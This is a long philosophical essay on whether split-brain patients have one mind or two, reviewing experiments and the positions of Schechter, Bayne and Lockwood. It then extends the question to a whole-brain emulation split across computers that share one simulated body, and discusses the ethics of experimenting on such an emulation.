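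On half the trials, the X took the same path in both grids. On the other half the paths differed, so a person who saw both grids had two sequences to remember. Two people with intact brains fell to chance on these trials, but J.W. did equally well whether the paths were the same or different. Gazzaniga proposes that the intact brain combined the two grids into one large problem, while each of J.W.'s hemispheres had its own small problem.

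Volz and colleagues attribute this result to "split-brain patients", but in Gazzaniga's account it comes from one patient and two controls. That is a small sample for a general claim, although the difference between chance and normal performance is large.

Luck and colleagues (1994) tested visual search, in which a person looks for one target among many other items. The time this takes usually grows with the number of items, n:

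T = a + s·n,

where s is the extra time per item and a is the time for everything else, such as pressing the button. If two independent searchers each take half of the display, they work at the same time and

T = a + s·n/2.

Volz and colleagues report that split-brain patients found the target roughly twice as fast when the display was divided between the two sides as when it was all on one side. With the divided display, each extra item added only half as much time. People with intact brains gained nothing from dividing it.

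The two hemispheres also seem to search in different ways. *Guided Visual Search Is a Left-Hemisphere Process in Split-Brain Patients* reports that in three patients, only the left hemisphere could limit its search to the relevant items, even though the right hemisphere was sometimes faster. Reuter-Lorenz and Miller describe another experiment in which patients copied two different shapes at once, one with each hand, faster and more accurately than people with intact brains.

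The patients followed the instructions and gave sensible answers in all of these tests, and they never had to disagree with themselves. The evidence of two streams came from how well or how quickly they performed.

### Pinto's objection

According to Volz and colleagues, Pinto and colleagues were not convinced that these results show separate spheres of consciousness. They pointed out that in some experiments, people with intact brains also do better when a display is divided between the two sides. Tasks where people follow several moving objects at once provide good evidence for this. Alvarez, Gill and Cavanagh note that healthy people select objects on the left and right independently when tracking them, but not when searching a display.

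Volz and colleagues replied that both experiments they had cited included healthy controls, and that the controls showed no sign of two independent capacities. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the patients were doing what anyone can do.

Split-brain patients' extra capacity in tracking tasks shows that surgery separated more of their processing than is separate in other people, but it is weaker evidence that they are two subjects. If the two halves of a healthy person's visual field can work independently during tracking, and nobody concludes that she becomes two subjects, then independent processing is compatible with one subject. Inferring two subjects from the patients' greater separation requires a further premise about how much separation is enough.

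### What the hemispheres still share

Other results suggest that the separation is incomplete. In a test that Gazzaniga describes, J.W. saw a digit in one of two boxes and pressed a key to indicate whether it was odd or even. Before the digit appeared, arrows showed him where to expect it. When arrows on both sides pointed to the same box, he could prepare for it. When they pointed to different boxes, his response times were closest to those on trials with no useful cue. If each hemisphere could attend to its own box, he should have been prepared for both. Gazzaniga concluded that the patients, like everyone else, can prepare for an event in only one place at a time.

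The hemispheres also seem to draw on a common supply of mental effort. Holtzman and Gazzaniga had each hemisphere remember shapes. One hemisphere remembered three different shapes better when the other received the same shape three times than when the other also received three different shapes. In a later test, one hemisphere learned ten words while the other learned two, ten or twenty. The hemisphere with ten words did better when the other had fewer. The effect was statistically reliable in J.W. but not in V.P. alone.

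These findings seem to conflict with the search experiments, but preparing for an event in a particular place may depend on a different attention system from searching a display. A shared supply of effort is also weaker evidence for a single subject than it might seem. Two subjects who relied on the same brain stem could slow each other down, just as running a bath in one flat may lower the water pressure in the flat next door.

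People who agree that the hemispheres perceive and remember separately but share attention and effort can still disagree about how many subjects there are. Volz and colleagues think there are two closely interacting streams of consciousness, mainly because the right hemisphere can match pictures with words and related objects, hold them in memory and start appropriate actions without the left hemisphere's knowledge. They find it hard to believe that it could do this without being conscious.

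*Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* argues that a sceptic would be wrong to compare the right hemisphere's abilities to blindsight. A thirsty patient with blindsight could say where an object was but did not reach for it, although it was a glass of water. In the key-ring experiment, by contrast, a split-brain patient's left hand finds a key among other objects by touch, which requires understanding the word "key" and using it to guide a deliberate search.

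### Two thinkers and one person

Schechter accepts that split-brain patients have two minds but holds that each patient is one person. Her case for two minds depends on the difference between direct and indirect interaction. Mental states interact directly when they affect one another within a mind, as when seeing a key makes you think of your front door. They interact indirectly when one affects the other only through action and perception.

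Schechter discusses the patient in the key-ring experiment, who cannot say which word appeared on the left. But if he points to a picture of a key with his left hand and then looks at it, he can say "key", and he may even work out that this was the word on the left. The right hemisphere's perception has caused a judgement in the left hemisphere, but in the way that one person's perception affects another's. If you had seen the word and I watched you point to the picture, I could work out the word too.

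Cross-cuing does not undermine Schechter's claim that there are two thinkers, because however fast and subtle the cues become, they are still actions that the other hemisphere perceives. Connections beneath the cortex are a harder problem for her, because they carry emotions and perhaps some crude visual information between the hemispheres without any action. Her 2018 book devotes a chapter to this objection and considers whether two minds could overlap instead of being separate.

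If there are two thinkers, it seems odd that neither notices the other. Schechter identifies three features of the patients' self-consciousness: the hemispheres do not recognise each other, both identify with the whole patient, and neither can distinguish itself from the other.

People normally tell themselves apart from others by their bodies, since another person stands somewhere else, speaks with a different voice and moves independently. But a split-brain patient's two hemispheres feel the same body from the inside, hear the same voice and see the same face in the mirror. If the left hand picks up a cup, the left hemisphere has no second person to whom it could attribute the movement, so it takes the movement as the patient's own, perhaps as a slightly odd one. The patient in Koch's account said that her left hand often did things on its own, but she did not suggest that someone else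 was moving it.

Personhood, as Schechter understands it, requires a kind of self-consciousness that people exercise in dealing with one another. When the speaking hemisphere promises "I'll be there at six", "I" means the whole patient, who has to make the trip and whom other people will hold to the promise. Neither hemisphere can make a promise that commits only itself, because neither distinguishes itself from the other. For Schechter, the two hemispheres therefore form one agent in their relations with other people, and this is why the patient counts as one person.

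One can object that this makes personhood depend on ignorance, since a patient could learn from split-brain research that her right hemisphere might be a separate thinker. But that knowledge presumably would not let her tell, as an action happens, which thinker is responsible for it.

On Schechter's view, a split-brain patient has two thinkers who both take themselves to be the patient, so they have little reason to compete. Unified behaviour and the absence of mutual recognition are therefore about as likely with two thinkers as with one.

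### One consciousness that changes sides

Bayne defends the view that a split-brain patient has one consciousness, which moves between the hemispheres. The idea came from the psychologist Jerre Levy, who had worked on the experiments with composite faces. Her group also used words, patterns and drawings of objects. The patients nearly always gave one answer, and the hemisphere that had not answered showed no disagreement in words or expression.

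Levy and her colleagues first concluded that each hemisphere consciously perceived its own half of the picture. Levy later asked why, in that case, neither ever objected to the other's answer. She proposed that only the hemisphere active at the time had a conscious perception, which Bayne calls the switch model. On this model, asking patients to name the face activates the left hemisphere and makes them conscious of the right half of the picture, while asking them to match it by appearance favours the right hemisphere and consciousness of the left half. The patient shown KEY and RING would be conscious of each word at some point but never of both at once.

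Experiments that present stimuli on both sides at once support the model. Teng and Sperry found that six patients could report digits or dots shown on either side alone but missed a great many when stimuli appeared on both sides. In *Fate of neglected targets*, Reuter-Lorenz, Nozawa and colleagues (1995) found that J.W.'s accuracy in reporting targets on the left dropped by 34% when targets also appeared on the right. The single focus of attention and the shared supply of effort also fit one consciousness better than two.

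The memory and search experiments are harder for the switch model to explain. In the memory test, the X appeared in both grids at the same moment for only 0.15 seconds. To follow both paths, J.W.'s consciousness would have had to move across and back four times, or catch up from a fading trace after each jump. In the search experiments, searching the two halves of a display in turn would be no faster than searching one half containing all the items.

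Bayne argues that the right hemisphere is not always unconscious, since it can do tasks too complex for an unconscious system. This makes it harder for him to reply that the inactive hemisphere did its share of the work unconsciously. If remembering a sequence is complex enough to be evidence of consciousness when the right hemisphere does it alone, it is difficult to see why it would not be when the left hemisphere is busy as well.

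The frown after a wrong guess in Gazzaniga's colour test resembles the disagreement that Levy did not find. But it doesn't refute the switch model, because consciousness could have moved to the right hemisphere between the guess and the frown.

Bayne considers why patients rarely notice such changes. The changes might seldom happen outside the laboratory, if the left hemisphere is conscious most of the time, or the surgery might damage patients' ability to notice them. For comparison, he cites Bisiach and Luzzatti's study of patients who ignored the left side of space after brain damage. When asked to describe Milan's cathedral square as if they stood with their backs to the cathedral, they left out the buildings on their left. When they imagined facing the cathedral from the opposite end, they named those buildings but left out the ones they had just described, and the contradiction didn't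 trouble them.

A critic can also object that the switch model describes two streams of consciousness that take turns. Bayne answers that consciousness is unified at a given time if one overall experience includes everything the subject is experiencing then, and that the switch model allows this. He adds that structures beneath the cortex provide continuity while the contents of consciousness change.

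### Experiences that are partly unified

The philosopher Michael Lockwood developed another possibility, partial unity. Suppose a patient sees KEY with her right hemisphere and RING with her left, and also feels anxious. Anxiety can spread through the brain stem, so the feeling might be unified with both visual experiences even though they are not unified with each other. She would then have neither one fully unified consciousness nor two completely separate ones.

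Partial unity fits the mixed evidence well, because it allows the hemispheres to be separate in their perception of words and shapes but joined in emotion or in a crude sense of the surroundings. Bayne agrees that the experiments seem to favour partial unity over two separate streams of consciousness. But a supporter of two streams can say that an anxious patient has two feelings of anxiety with a common cause, one in each stream. No behavioural test could easily distinguish one shared feeling from two identical ones.

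The main objection is that partial unity may make no sense. If the anxiety is experienced together with KEY and also with RING, it seems all three must be experienced together. Lockwood himself had doubts about partial unity. Bayne says the trouble goes beyond our being unable to imagine such an experience. We can't imagine being a bat either, but we can easily conceive that bats have experiences. He finds it hard even to conceive that there is something it is like to be a partially unified subject.

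The fact that some people find partial unity inconceivable is a reason for caution about accepting it, but perhaps not a strong one. They are judging from experience that has presumably always been unified. Bayne admits that someone could share his intuition that partial unity is inconceivable and still think the experimental evidence outweighs it. If partial unity is possible, the question "one subject or two?" may have no exact answer, as Nagel suspected.

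### Feeling like one

All of these accounts must separately explain why the patient feels like one person, because the number of subjects can differ from the number there seem to be. In *Singularity and consciousness*, de Haan, Scholte and colleagues (2021) propose that perception, language, memory and attention mostly run side by side without being integrated, and that a sense of being one arises when the surroundings demand one coherent response. A person has only one body, which can't turn both left and right at a corner. She also can't say two things at once, so she has to put her thoughts into words one at a time.

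They support the proposal with disorders that can affect awareness and the sense of being one person separately. People with hemispatial neglect lose awareness of one side of their surroundings but still feel like one person. In depersonalisation, people feel detached from themselves or lose the sense that they are the ones acting, but may still perceive the world clearly.

The researchers also scanned DDC's brain while he rested. Resting people usually show ten networks of regions that are active together, most of which span both hemispheres. The researchers matched several of these networks to seven patterns of activity in DDC. Five of the seven were substantially symmetrical, with correlations between the two sides of 0.35 to 0.55. Because DDC's callosum was gone, they attributed this symmetry to deeper structures, which they think belong to the system that forms intentions and plans actions.

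The scan offers limited support for this proposal, which says that a sense of being one arises when a person has to respond. DDC was lying still with nothing to respond to. A common signal from the brain stem could also explain the match, as it could in the patient whom Uddin and colleagues scanned.

Even if the proposal is right, it does not settle the number of subjects. De Haan and colleagues think one subject may have all the unintegrated experiences, but they recognise that two agents could each mistakenly believe they were the only one. Two subjects in one body would face the same demands from the same surroundings, so the need for a single response could make each feel like the only one.

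### Asking the patient

Patients say they feel unchanged after the operation, but this is less direct evidence of a single subject than it may seem, because in most patients the left hemisphere produces the speech. When an examiner asks whether there are two of them, the left hemisphere answers from what it has access to, which includes the right hemisphere's experiences only through cues and whatever information crosses beneath the cortex.

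A patient's report of feeling like one person is weak evidence that the patient is one subject. Suppose, for illustration, that a patient who is one subject would say "I feel like one person" 99% of the time, and that the speaking half of a patient who is two would say so 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1.04, lower than the ratio for ordinary behaviour. Testimony is usually good evidence about experience because the speaker has the experience in question, but here the disagreement is about an experience that the speaker may not have.

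The left hemisphere also tends to explain actions that it did not start. Gazzaniga calls this ability the interpreter. Reuter-Lorenz and Miller say it produces a continuing narrative that explains, often wrongly, behaviour originating elsewhere in the brain, including the right hemisphere. If the left hand chooses a picture for a reason that only the right hemisphere has, the patient may confidently give a different reason. The explanation makes the actions sound like those of one agent, whether or not they are.

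Brain damage can produce much stranger errors about oneself. In 1885 the neurologist Constantin von Monakow described a patient with damage on both sides of the brain who denied being blind but complained a good deal about his other problems. Similarly, De Haan and colleagues point out that when a split-brain patient looks straight ahead, each hemisphere receives only half of the scene, yet the patient does not report that half of it is missing.

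Questioning the right hemisphere would be of limited help. In patients whose right hemisphere understands language, an examiner could ask it how many subjects there are and let the left hand choose an answer. But on Schechter's account, the right hemisphere identifies with the whole patient just as the left does, so it would probably also answer "one", and the agreement between hemispheres would not be evidence of one subject.

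If split-brain patients often reported the presence of someone else, that would favour two subjects, because such reports would be surprising from a person with one consciousness. According to Schechter, one of van Wagenen's patients briefly began to refer to herself in the third person after surgery, but a single episode after a brain operation could have many other causes.

Long before the first of these operations, the psychologist William McDougall wanted his own corpus callosum cut if he ever developed an incurable disease, and he tried to persuade the physiologist Charles Sherrington to do it. McDougall predicted that his consciousness would stay undivided, and thought this would be the best possible evidence for something like a soul. Sherrington never performed the operation. If he had, McDougall's left hemisphere would probably have reported an undivided consciousness, whether or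 not the right hemisphere had a consciousness of its own.

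## An emulated brain divided between computers that share one simulated body

The operation would have been irreversible for McDougall, but a researcher could divide a whole-brain emulation, reconnect it and divide it again, while recording every signal that passed between the halves. She could also cut connections that no surgeon would cut in a patient, to find out how much two hemispheres can share when only a body joins them.

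No one has emulated a human brain, so this can't be tested. Engineers already know how to pass signals between machines running one simulation, but predictions about how a divided emulation would behave, including whether its halves would cue each other at all, are inferred from split-brain patients.

### How far brain emulation has come

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) described what it would take to emulate a human brain, when the idea was largely theoretical. They assumed that an emulation might also have to reproduce some of the body's workings, though not all.

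Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed the progress since then in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They keep the 2008 distinction between a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation, which matches them because it has the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on a woman's diary could imitate her writing, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons.

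Meaningful progress in brain emulation has so far been limited to small animals. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, of the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Some simulations approach the size of a human brain, but they use simplified neurons and are run to test the hardware.

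Several groups have connected a fly's wiring to a simulated body. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems claimed the first whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours in a body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had published code for the brain model, which came from an earlier paper, but not for the part that joined it to the body. That September, videos of fly brains playing computer games spread online. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports a search for the code behind them, which found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. It also points out that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their strength or delay.

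Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran such a loop in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They put an untrained network of 172,433 neurons in a simulated fly, and the fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources. It reached 18% when the network's connections were shuffled.

Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt that experiment and disputes what it showed. His version reached about 23 of the 32 sources. When he switched off a hand-written rule that slowed the legs on the side with more odour, it reached about two, no better than a random walk. The network had contributed a single number that scaled the rule, and when he fixed that number, a shuffled network navigated just as well. His rebuild did not match the original score, so the dispute is unresolved. In his own experiments, the wiring produced reflexes, rhythms in single legs and steering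 commands, but he had to add engineered controllers for six-legged walking and stable flight.

A ready-made walking controller would make it harder to judge a divided emulation by how it moves, because the controller coordinates the legs whichever half of the brain sends the command. The body would walk as though one agent were in charge, even if the halves shared no information.

### Spreading a brain over several machines

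Large brain models need several machines mainly because of memory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single graphics processor could do the arithmetic for a mouse brain in real time. But the model would need one to two terabytes of memory, and their example processor holds at most 288 gigabytes, so it would take four to seven of them just to store the model.

*Distributed simulation of polychronous and plastic spiking neural networks* (2013) describes a common way to divide the work. Each process, a running program with its own memory, takes a cluster of neurons and all the synapses that lead into them. When a neuron fires, its process sends messages to the processes that hold the receiving synapses, and these keep track of when the neuron fired. Each synapse then adds its own transmission delay before it affects the receiving neuron. *Gaussian and exponential lateral connectivity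 on distributed spiking neural network simulation* (2018) describes a version in which a process first sends each partner a count of the impulses it has for that partner, then sends the impulses themselves only if the count is above zero.

The delay between a neuron firing and its impulse taking effect makes the division harmless. In Muñoz Arias's fly networks, this delay is 1.8 milliseconds, and simulated time advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. If two machines shared such a network, each could run 18 steps before it had to wait for the other's messages. Waiting takes up real time but no simulated time, so even if a message took an hour to travel, the receiving neuron would get the impulse at the same simulated moment as it would on a single chip.

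The longer impulses take to travel between simulated neurons, the less often the computers holding those neurons need to exchange them. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) suggests that computers holding different areas of the cortex could exchange impulses much less often than computers that divide one area between them.

Dividing an emulated brain between computers severs none of its connections as long as every message between the computers arrives on time in the simulation. The emulation would make the same movements and give the same answers on one computer or a thousand. Anyone who thinks that consciousness depends on the computation a brain performs should therefore expect a single mind in both cases.

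### When messages stop arriving

The question of whether an emulation is divided arises only when the partition on one computer keeps running without impulses it should have received. A researcher might cause this on purpose. An operator might also cause it unintentionally, because passing impulses between machines is the main bottleneck in large distributed simulations, according to *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025). An emulation that steers a robot or talks to people has to respond in real time, so its operator might set a deadline and discard impulses that arrive late. The emulation might then lose one impulse in a hundred when traffic between machines is light and most of them when it is heavy.

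The effect of losing the messages between machines depends on how the emulated brain is divided among them. Some programs assign neurons to machines in turn so that each machine has an equal share of the work. Every machine then holds neurons from every part of the brain, so losing the messages would damage every area at once. To produce anything like a split-brain patient, the division has to run between the hemispheres.

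An engineer might divide the brain at the midline to limit traffic between the computers. In *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, Rosen and Halgren (2022) used brain scans and microscope counts to estimate that about 2.4 billion fibres join different areas of the human cortex, of which about 260 million cross the corpus callosum. Only about a tenth of these long-range fibres would therefore have to run through the network.

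### One cycle of the shared body

Suppose the left and right hemispheres run on separate machines, the network discards every message between them, and a third program simulates the body and its surroundings. Muñoz Arias's timetable for an undivided fly shows what one cycle of the simulation could look like.

Once every simulated millisecond, the body program reads the sensors and converts data such as joint angles and contact with objects into firing rates for particular sensory neurons. Each partition advances by 0.1 milliseconds. The body program collects the impulses from both partitions' motor neurons and converts them into forces at the joints. It then moves the body and everything it touches forward in ten smaller steps, and the next sensations come from the changed body and world.

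Nearly all the commands to the left fingers come from the right partition, but both partitions help to move the upper arms, the eyes and much of the face, so the program has to add their commands together when it converts them into forces. If the right partition pulls the left arm towards a cup and the left partition pulls it back, the arm moves according to the difference. Neither partition receives the other's command; each can only feel the arm resist, which is itself a cue.

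The cues seen in patients could reappear wherever the body program stores the result of a movement and later passes it back as a sensation. But each cue depends on a detail that a programmer might leave out.

| Cue | Route through the body program | Lost if the program has no |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the eyes or head | Angle of the eye or neck, then position sense in both partitions | Position signals from the eye and neck muscles |
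| Pressing a sharp point into the left hand | Force on the skin, then pain in both partitions | Pain pathway to the same side |
| Tracing letters on the right hand | Moving contact on the skin, then fine touch in the left partition | Detailed skin |
| Striking an object | Collision, then sound at both ears | Sound from collisions |
| Frowning after a wrong guess | Tension in the face, then feeling from the face | Facial muscles and sensation |
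| Drawing | Marks on a simulated page, then sight | Surfaces that keep marks |
| Speaking aloud | Voice, then hearing in both partitions | Sound of its own voice |

The last row matters most, because speech is the richest cue a patient has. An emulation that communicates by sending text to a user's screen, and never hears itself, would lose that cue. Simulated bodies are still crude, so the halves of an early emulation would probably have fewer ways to inform each other than a patient's hemispheres do.

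### Sharing the brain stem, the senses or the body

A split-brain patient keeps one brain stem, but someone dividing an emulated human brain would have to decide what to do with the brain stem and other central parts. The controller in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), for example, groups the fly's wiring into left, central and right compartments.

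If both partitions keep exchanging impulses with a single brain stem, the emulation resembles a split-brain patient. Any success at combining information could then have come from the body or from the brain stem, and researchers would face the same dispute over DDC, though with much better records.

The designer could instead give each partition its own copy of the whole brain stem. The copies would start in the same state but soon diverge, because their hemispheres would send them different signals. One might be drowsy while the other was alert. Since the body has only one pair of lungs, the program would need a rule for combining two breathing commands, such as averaging them. Each partition might then feel the other's alarm as a change in its own breathing.

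Dividing the brain stem down the middle would be the cleanest design for studying cross-cuing, because the body would be the only link between the two halves. It would also be the design least like any human patient. Half a brain stem might fail to keep its hemisphere awake or the body breathing, and such a failure would provide no evidence about cross-cuing.

The designer faces a similar choice with the senses. If each partition gets the half of the scene that its hemisphere normally receives, lateralised presentation works as it does in patients. Sending the whole scene to both is harder, because the right hemisphere's early visual areas have neurons only for the left half. The designer would have to copy each hemisphere's visual areas into the other partition. Both partitions would then read KEY and RING, and both hands would pick the key ring. The result would look like a reunited mind,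 but the shared input would explain it, and the partitions' memories, plans and private thoughts would be as separate as before.

Finally, the designer could move each partition into its own body in the same simulated kitchen. Each would control one side of its body well and the other side badly. When the left partition saw the other body reach for a cup, it could attribute the movement to someone else. This would probably end the confusion Schechter describes, in which neither hemisphere can tell itself from the other.

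The move need not change anything inside either partition. Anyone who counts two subjects afterwards has to say whether there were already two before. Either there were, and the shared body only hid the second, or there was one, and the shared body united the partitions, as Hurley would allow. Someone who finds the second answer hard to accept has a reason to doubt that cuing unites split-brain patients' minds.

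### Impulses across the boundary and cues around it

Rosen and Halgren's count makes it possible to compare what the uncut boundary carries with what cues replace. The number of impulses that cross each second is

S = n · r,

where n is the number of fibres and r is the average number of impulses each carries per second. Among the measurements from mouse motor cortex in *Multiscale model of primary motor cortex circuits*, two classes of cell had typical rates of 0.3 and 3.2 impulses a second while the animals were awake and quiet. With 260 million fibres, those rates give 78 million and 832 million impulses a second. If each message takes eight bytes, the network between the partitions has to carry between 0.6 and 6.7 gigabytes for every simulated second.

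An impulse is not the same thing as a bit, but the rates set a ceiling on the information. Divide time into slices of length Δ, short enough that a fibre fires at most once in each. The chance of an impulse in a slice is p = rΔ, and the most information the fibre can carry per second is

C = [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] / Δ.

With one-millisecond slices, this comes to about 4 bits a second at the lower rate and 31 at the higher. The whole callosum could then carry at most about 1 billion to 8 billion bits a second. The earlier guess of 2 billion, based on the optic nerve, lies in that range.

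L.B. and C.C. received a digit at 3 to 5 bits a second, and the lower ceiling is at least 200 million times as high. The true flow must be well below the ceiling because neighbouring fibres often carry similar signals. The firing rates also come from mice and may be wrong for people. When Rosen and Halgren repeated their calculation with a different method of tracing fibres, they found only 110 million in the callosum. But if only one bit in a thousand were new information, the boundary would still carry about 200,000 times as much as the digit test. Even a tiny part of the callosum would carry more than the test did. In Rosen and Halgren's main estimate, a typical pair of areas in opposite hemispheres shares about 1,300 fibres, which would carry 400 to 4,000 impulses a second.

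Coordinated movement may need only a fraction of the normal traffic. In *FlyCNS*, Zhang, Lin and Lu (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot in which a separate module controlled each leg and exchanged messages with a central coordinator. Sending every message took 8,224 bits per control step, and the robot scored 0.93 to 0.94 for following its commands. With 21–22% of that traffic, it still scored 0.88. The choice of messages mattered a lot. Another controller, which sent slightly more but learned what to send without a pattern taken from fly wiring, scored 0.44 on one of the two tests.

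The robot had learned to work within its limit, so it is a better model of a practised patient than of one just out of surgery. Its modules also exchanged far more than a few bits. The experiment supports the idea that a divided emulation could move like a single agent, but it is not evidence about how many subjects there would be.

### A display that both partitions can read

A designer could give the body something no patient has, such as a small wrist screen that both partitions can see. Writing on it with a finger would change little, because the finger would limit the exchange however fast the screen was. Zheng and Meister estimate that people produce about 10 bits of deliberate behaviour a second.

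To do better, the body program would have to read the activity of neurons directly and display it. The optic nerve would then limit the transfer to about 10 million bits a second, or 1% of the lower ceiling for the callosum. Each partition would also have to learn to read the display, though after enough practice it might do so without noticing.

The designer could go further and deliver the signals directly to the synapses where callosal fibres used to end, at the simulated time they would have arrived. That would restore the callosum. A long series of small improvements connects cuing with a finger to a restored callosum, and none of them is an obvious point for two subjects to become one.

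Other writers have imagined the same series from the opposite end, starting with separate people. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) describe linking two brains as a split-brain operation in reverse, and guess from the size of the callosum that it would take "probably at least millions" of connections. They assume that split-brain surgery leaves two conscious minds, which many philosophers dispute. Zohny and Savulescu sketch cases along a spectrum from loosely connected pairs to fully merged minds. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics describes a proposal by Watanabe to join a living hemisphere to an artificial one through an artificial corpus callosum, so that a single consciousness spans both. All three cases assume a link between brains. A display that the eyes have to read is not such a link, and under most theories it would count as a very good cue.

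On global workspace theory, a fast display could give each partition's workspace excellent information about the other and still leave two workspaces, unless contents from both sides competed for a place in the same one.

### When the body is also a program

In a patient, the skull is at least a physical boundary between the brain and the rest of the body. In an emulation, the neurons and the muscles are both numbers in memory that a program updates, and a programmer chose which of those numbers to call the "body".

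The designer of a simulated body can choose how fast its muscles respond, which weakens Clark's objection to Hurley that muscles are too slow. Cutting the response time from 50 milliseconds to 1 would let a muscle pass on 97% of a signal that varies 40 times a second, up from about 8%. Muñoz Arias replaced his simulated fly's muscles with motors by editing a configuration file, and the fly still resisted a push on its leg in 39 of 40 versions. With fast muscles and precise sensation, a loop through the simulated body could come much closer to doing what nerve fibres do.

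This helps Hurley's view, because she never thought that the skull mattered, but it also makes it harder to say what her view counts as part of the subject. She described a cluster of causes centred on the organism, and a divided emulation has no organism apart from the programs. If a connection through the body program were enough to join two partitions, then every emulated person in one virtual world might be joined too, since a single physics program would move them all. Hurley would need to explain why a loop through a shared arm unites and a loop through a shared room does not. The natural answer is that the loop through the arm is faster and richer, and this answer does not depend on where the arm is.

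Theories that tie consciousness to the hardware face a different difficulty. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends only on physical causes in the machines. An emulation running on two machines could therefore be physically divided even if it lost no messages and its neurons behaved exactly as they would on one. Moving it to one machine might change how many conscious systems existed, or whether there were any, without changing any simulated impulse. The emulation could not notice the change, because its thoughts and reports would be the same.

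The reverse can happen too. If an operator discards every impulse between the partitions, the machines may still swap counts of waiting impulses and keep in step with the same body program. On a hardware theory, those signals are real physical connections even though no simulated neuron receives anything through them. A hardware theorist therefore has to examine the chips and cables to count subjects, and could ignore dropped messages. Someone who thinks the computation matters has to examine which messages are dropped, and could largely ignore the chips and cables.

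### Replaying from one saved state

Researchers can control an emulation more fully than they can a patient. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of models that join brains to bodies, notes that simulations let researchers alter both the neural controller and the body without restriction. A researcher could save the state of every neuron, synapse, joint and object in a divided emulation, along with the random numbers the program will use. She could then rerun the same moment repeatedly with one thing changed.

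Suppose she discards all messages between the partitions, divides the brain stem and saves the state just before a picture appears. In two otherwise identical runs from that state, the right partition receives a picture of a key in one and a cup in the other. If the program is deterministic, the left partition behaves identically in both runs until something about the picture reaches it. The log would show when its sensations first differed, to a fraction of a millisecond, and which muscle or object caused the difference. Muñoz Arias's program came close to this standard of determinism. It matched two other simulators impulse for impulse and gave identical results on two operating systems.

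The left partition may not use a difference in sensation as a cue. Small differences can grow in a network that feeds back on itself, and most of them would have nothing to do with the answer. The researcher can test this by running the key trial again while feeding the left partition the body sensations recorded in the cup trial. If it now says "cup", those sensations were carrying the answer, and if it still says "key", the answer is reaching it by another route that she has missed.

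She can also freeze the body from the moment the picture appears until the left partition answers, much as Gazzaniga fixed his monkeys' heads. Freezing is simpler than using the replayed recordings, but suddenly being unable to move would feel odd and might disturb the answer. Speech also needs the mouth to move, so she would have to unfreeze the speech muscles at the end or read the intended word from the motor neurons. The recordings avoid both problems.

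The fly experiments show why we should be suspicious when an emulation seems to share information between its partitions. When Minnick and colleagues replayed the fly's leg commands with its senses off, it reached 2% of the sources, and they concluded that it needed feedback. Muñoz Arias made the same check on his own walking controller. The female fly's network reached 5.0 sources with its senses working and 4.4 in the replay, a difference that could easily be chance. The shape of the path, rather than sensory feedback, had produced the success.

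By measuring the signals, this procedure could settle how much information passes through one emulation's body, by which muscle and how fast. Pinto's and Volz's groups could not settle this for DDC. The procedure would not show how many subjects the emulation contains, because a failure to combine KEY and RING would be as ambiguous here as it is in patients.

### Asking the emulation how it feels

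If the emulated person's speech came from the left hemisphere, only the left partition could answer questions about her feelings. It could say sincerely that she felt well and undivided while the right partition was in distress. Her report might never mention a pain that only the right partition receives, such as a dull pain from the left hand. This is an inference from split-brain patients, in whom emotion spreads between the hemispheres through the brain stem. In an emulation with a copied or divided brain stem, emotion would not spread this way, so the patients' contentment might not be reassuring in her case.

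Researchers could question the right partition by letting it choose answers with the left hand. As with a split-brain patient, its answers would be poor evidence about the number of subjects but could still be good evidence about pain or fear. A button that lets the left hand stop the experiment would be a simple precaution, provided that the right partition understood the button before the division and the left partition could not easily hold the hand back.

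Before dividing the emulation, researchers could log what happens in the right hemisphere when the whole person says that she is frightened or in pain, a record that no patient can provide. If the same pattern appeared in the right partition afterwards, it would be a warning that did not depend on speech. Its absence would be weaker evidence that the partition is not in distress, because the pattern might mean something different once the hemisphere is on its own.

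No one needs to act on these worries for current models. Mineault states flatly that the virtual flies are not conscious, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness and ethics out of their review. The worries would become practical with an emulated human, or perhaps an emulated mouse, because an operator could create the problem without meaning to. Dropping messages between computers to save bandwidth might leave behaviour almost unchanged, and the partition able to report a problem would notice little wrong.

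The test in the previous section would raise ethical problems. If the emulation is conscious, someone experiences every replay from the saved state, so a study that replays a frightening picture a thousand times frightens someone a thousand times. Ending the study is also difficult. Reconnecting the partitions joins two halves that now have different memories of the time apart, and nobody knows how well they would fit together after a month. Going back to the saved state avoids that, but it erases everything that either partition has lived through since. The whole person's prior consent would have to cover both outcomes, and after the division only one of the partitions could say in words that it had changed its mind.
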